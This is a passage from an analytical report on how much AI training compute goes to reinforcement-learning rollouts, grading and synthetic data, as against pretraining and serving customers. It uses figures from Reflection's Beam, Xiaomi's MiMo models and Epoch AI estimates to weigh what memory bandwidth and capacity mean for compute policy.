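Beam is the most informative entry because of its scale. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s, with 3.9 to 5.4 inference chips for each training chip, and generated over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks. Xiaomi's share is the lowest, but it excludes grading, which took another 12.7% of the cost. The graders are also models that read and write text, so inference took about 56% of the cost in all.

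These shares overstate the importance of memory bandwidth, because inference chips spend only part of their time decoding and some of it waiting. In the systems that *History Rhymes* describes, training can't start until the longest rollout is finished, so chips that generate shorter ones sit idle. Reflection avoided most of this waiting by training on finished rollouts while others continued. Its median rollout took 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. In one out of five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

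Prefill is also a large part of the work when models act as agents. Each tool result adds new text for the model to read. After each weight update, Reflection also had the model reread the whole history at the next turn. For much of the run, its inference chips processed more new input tokens than they generated, even though over 94% of the input was already cached. More bandwidth would barely speed up this prefill work.

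Xiaomi says its rollouts use the chips' arithmetic units well because so many run at once. Running that many takes a lot of memory capacity. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has ten attention layers that attend to the whole text, and its published dimensions imply a cache of about 51,000 bytes per token at 16-bit precision. Caching every token of one training step at once would take 140 to 190 TB, about as much memory as DeepSeek's entire V3 cluster has. Xiaomi doesn't need to hold them all at once, but a developer with less memory has to run fewer rollouts together and wait longer for each batch.

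The value of faster memory can be estimated from the rollout share. If rollouts take a share r of the chip time, and new chips have k times the bandwidth but the same arithmetic rate, then

greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − r + r ÷ k)

The H200 has 1.43 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Replacing H100s with H200s would speed up reinforcement learning by at most 15% if rollouts take 44% of the time, as at Xiaomi, by 33% if they take 82%, and by 40% if they take 95%. These estimates assume that all rollout time is spent reading memory, and they leave out the benefit of larger batches. Still, faster memory should help reinforcement learning much more than pretraining, and it would help produce better weights, not just run more copies of an existing model.

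Memory capacity also affects whether a developer can start a training run. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run on DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to V3, that used 512 AI processors. A version with most of its experts removed needed 64, and each step took 12 minutes instead of 50. Removing experts mainly saves memory, so this is some evidence that stored parameters set the minimum cluster size. It isn't a clean test, because removing experts also reduces communication between chips.

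### Reinforcement learning's share of a training run

Even if rollouts dominate reinforcement learning, the view that memory matters mainly for deployment remains mostly right if reinforcement learning is a tiny part of training. It was a tiny part for V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours (0.2%), and still a small part for R1, whose extra training took about 5% of V3's total.

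Developers have since reported a very wide range. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours of reinforcement learning out of about 53,000, or 1.4%, for a model built by continuing another model's pretraining. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 42 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens takes 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $12 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation for V3, so reinforcement learning probably cost about a fifth as much as pretraining.

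Reflection put far more into reinforcement learning. Its pretraining used about 135,000 chip-days, while four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips would use 294,000, more than twice as many. The true number is somewhat lower because Reflection didn't run at full capacity throughout. On these figures, inference chips accounted for more than half of the chip time across the two stages. The model is well behind the frontier, but its training shows that a developer can devote most of its final training run to work that resembles serving.

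The additional training improved these models. During reinforcement learning, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7, and its training cost $0.9 million. Reflection says Beam's abilities kept improving with more compute and showed no sign of a plateau.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always require so many rollouts. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, for 200 steps of 1,024 rollouts each, or about 205,000 rollouts in total. That is one five-hundredth of Beam's number. The model specializes in mathematics and science, whereas Reflection was training for many kinds of agent work. According to the same paper, DeepSeek-V3.2 went through thousands of steps of reinforcement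 learning on a mixture of tasks.

Preparing training data, like reinforcement learning, can require models to generate text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 team spent about 4.9 million chip-hours generating and filtering training data on the Frontier supercomputer. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about one million H100-hours. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Frontier's AMD chips are older and slower than H100s and the team used the data for the whole model family. Even so, counting only the final training run would leave out most of the inference used to develop these models.

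Training FLOP tends to understate this kind of work because memory-limited chips do less arithmetic per hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume for Epoch AI that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak rate in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. With those ranges, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys roughly half as many operations. (Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%, which would make the difference larger still.)

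### Research, final runs and customers

Even a perfect account of the final training run would cover only a small part of a lab's hardware. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training of released models.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
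| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. According to Bogaart and colleagues, final runs took less than 30% of this spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they listed in Hong Kong.

The totals for those two companies come from their share documents, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu divided each model's training FLOP by an assumed rate of arithmetic per chip, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's figure, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The overall finding is fairly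 robust, since final runs would have to cost several times the estimates to account for most of the spending at OpenAI or Z.ai.

Serving customers also takes a large share of compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $6.8 billion on compute. About $4.1 billion of the compute spending, or 60%, went to developing models, and most of the rest presumably went to serving them. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of development compute as the other three companies' did, they would account for 6% to 14% of its compute spending.

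Research compute can improve models, so this breakdown doesn't show that most memory goes to deployment. At Anthropic, more than half of the compute seems to have gone towards making better models. But much of that work benefits future models, and many experiments fail. The amount of research hardware is therefore a better guide to how fast a company's models may improve than to what its current model can do.

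### The same chips do all of it

Reflection used racks of 72 linked GB300s for both training and its main inference work. It resized its trainer several times during the run, and spare servers in each rack ran lower-priority jobs. The inference chips ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. *INTELLECT-3* used vLLM, another serving program, behind the same kind of interface that outside customers would use. A chip generating rollouts therefore does nearly the same work as one serving customers, except that the rollouts are used to update the weights.

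Take a company with 10,000 B200s. It has 1,800 TB of HBM and a peak rate of 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 8 bits, and it could use them in any of these ways:

- At a fifth of the peak rate, it could repeat V3's pretraining in a little over four days.
- It could run reinforcement learning on about the scale of Beam's, with around 8,200 chips writing rollouts and 1,800 updating weights.
- It could serve about 670,000 simultaneous users of the 70-billion-parameter model from the background section.

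Installed memory and installed FLOP/s are the same in all three cases, so neither shows whether the company is building a stronger model or serving an old one to more people. Training FLOP avoids this problem, but an outsider can't determine it from the hardware alone, because it depends on which jobs the chips ran and for how long.

Ownership is also a poor guide. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so its chips may contribute to other companies' models. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A world or national total therefore includes much memory that has no connection with the most capable models.

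The links between chips might give an inspector a partial clue about what a data centre is doing. Large pretraining runs need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, whereas separate groups of inference chips can generate rollouts almost independently. So a data centre with weak links between its servers is unlikely to be pretraining a frontier model. It could still be generating rollouts for a model being trained at another site, and an inspector couldn't distinguish that work from serving customers by examining the hardware.

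### Figures that would settle it

The most useful disclosure would be a table of chip-hours for one frontier model, with separate entries for pretraining, synthetic data, rollouts, grading and weight updates. Reflection's figures come closest, but they cover only one open model, and the leading closed labs may divide their compute very differently. If rollouts and synthetic data took only a few percent of the total, the deployment view's assumption would be roughly right for frontier training. If they took more than half, a country's stock of fast memory would directly affect how quickly its labs could train new models.

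The rollout hours would need to be split further into prefill, decode and waiting, because faster memory mainly helps with decode. A lab could also measure the effect of memory directly by running the same reinforcement-learning recipe on equal numbers of H100s and H200s, which differ only in memory, and recording how long each takes to reach a given score. Repeating the test on H200s limited to 80 GB in software would separate the effect of bandwidth from the effect of capacity.

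For installed hardware, operators would have to report how many chip-hours went to customers, to research and to final training runs each quarter. Cloud companies already record which customer used which chips, since they bill by the hour. But they may not know what the customer was doing, and rollouts look so much like ordinary serving that the breakdown would have to come from the labs.
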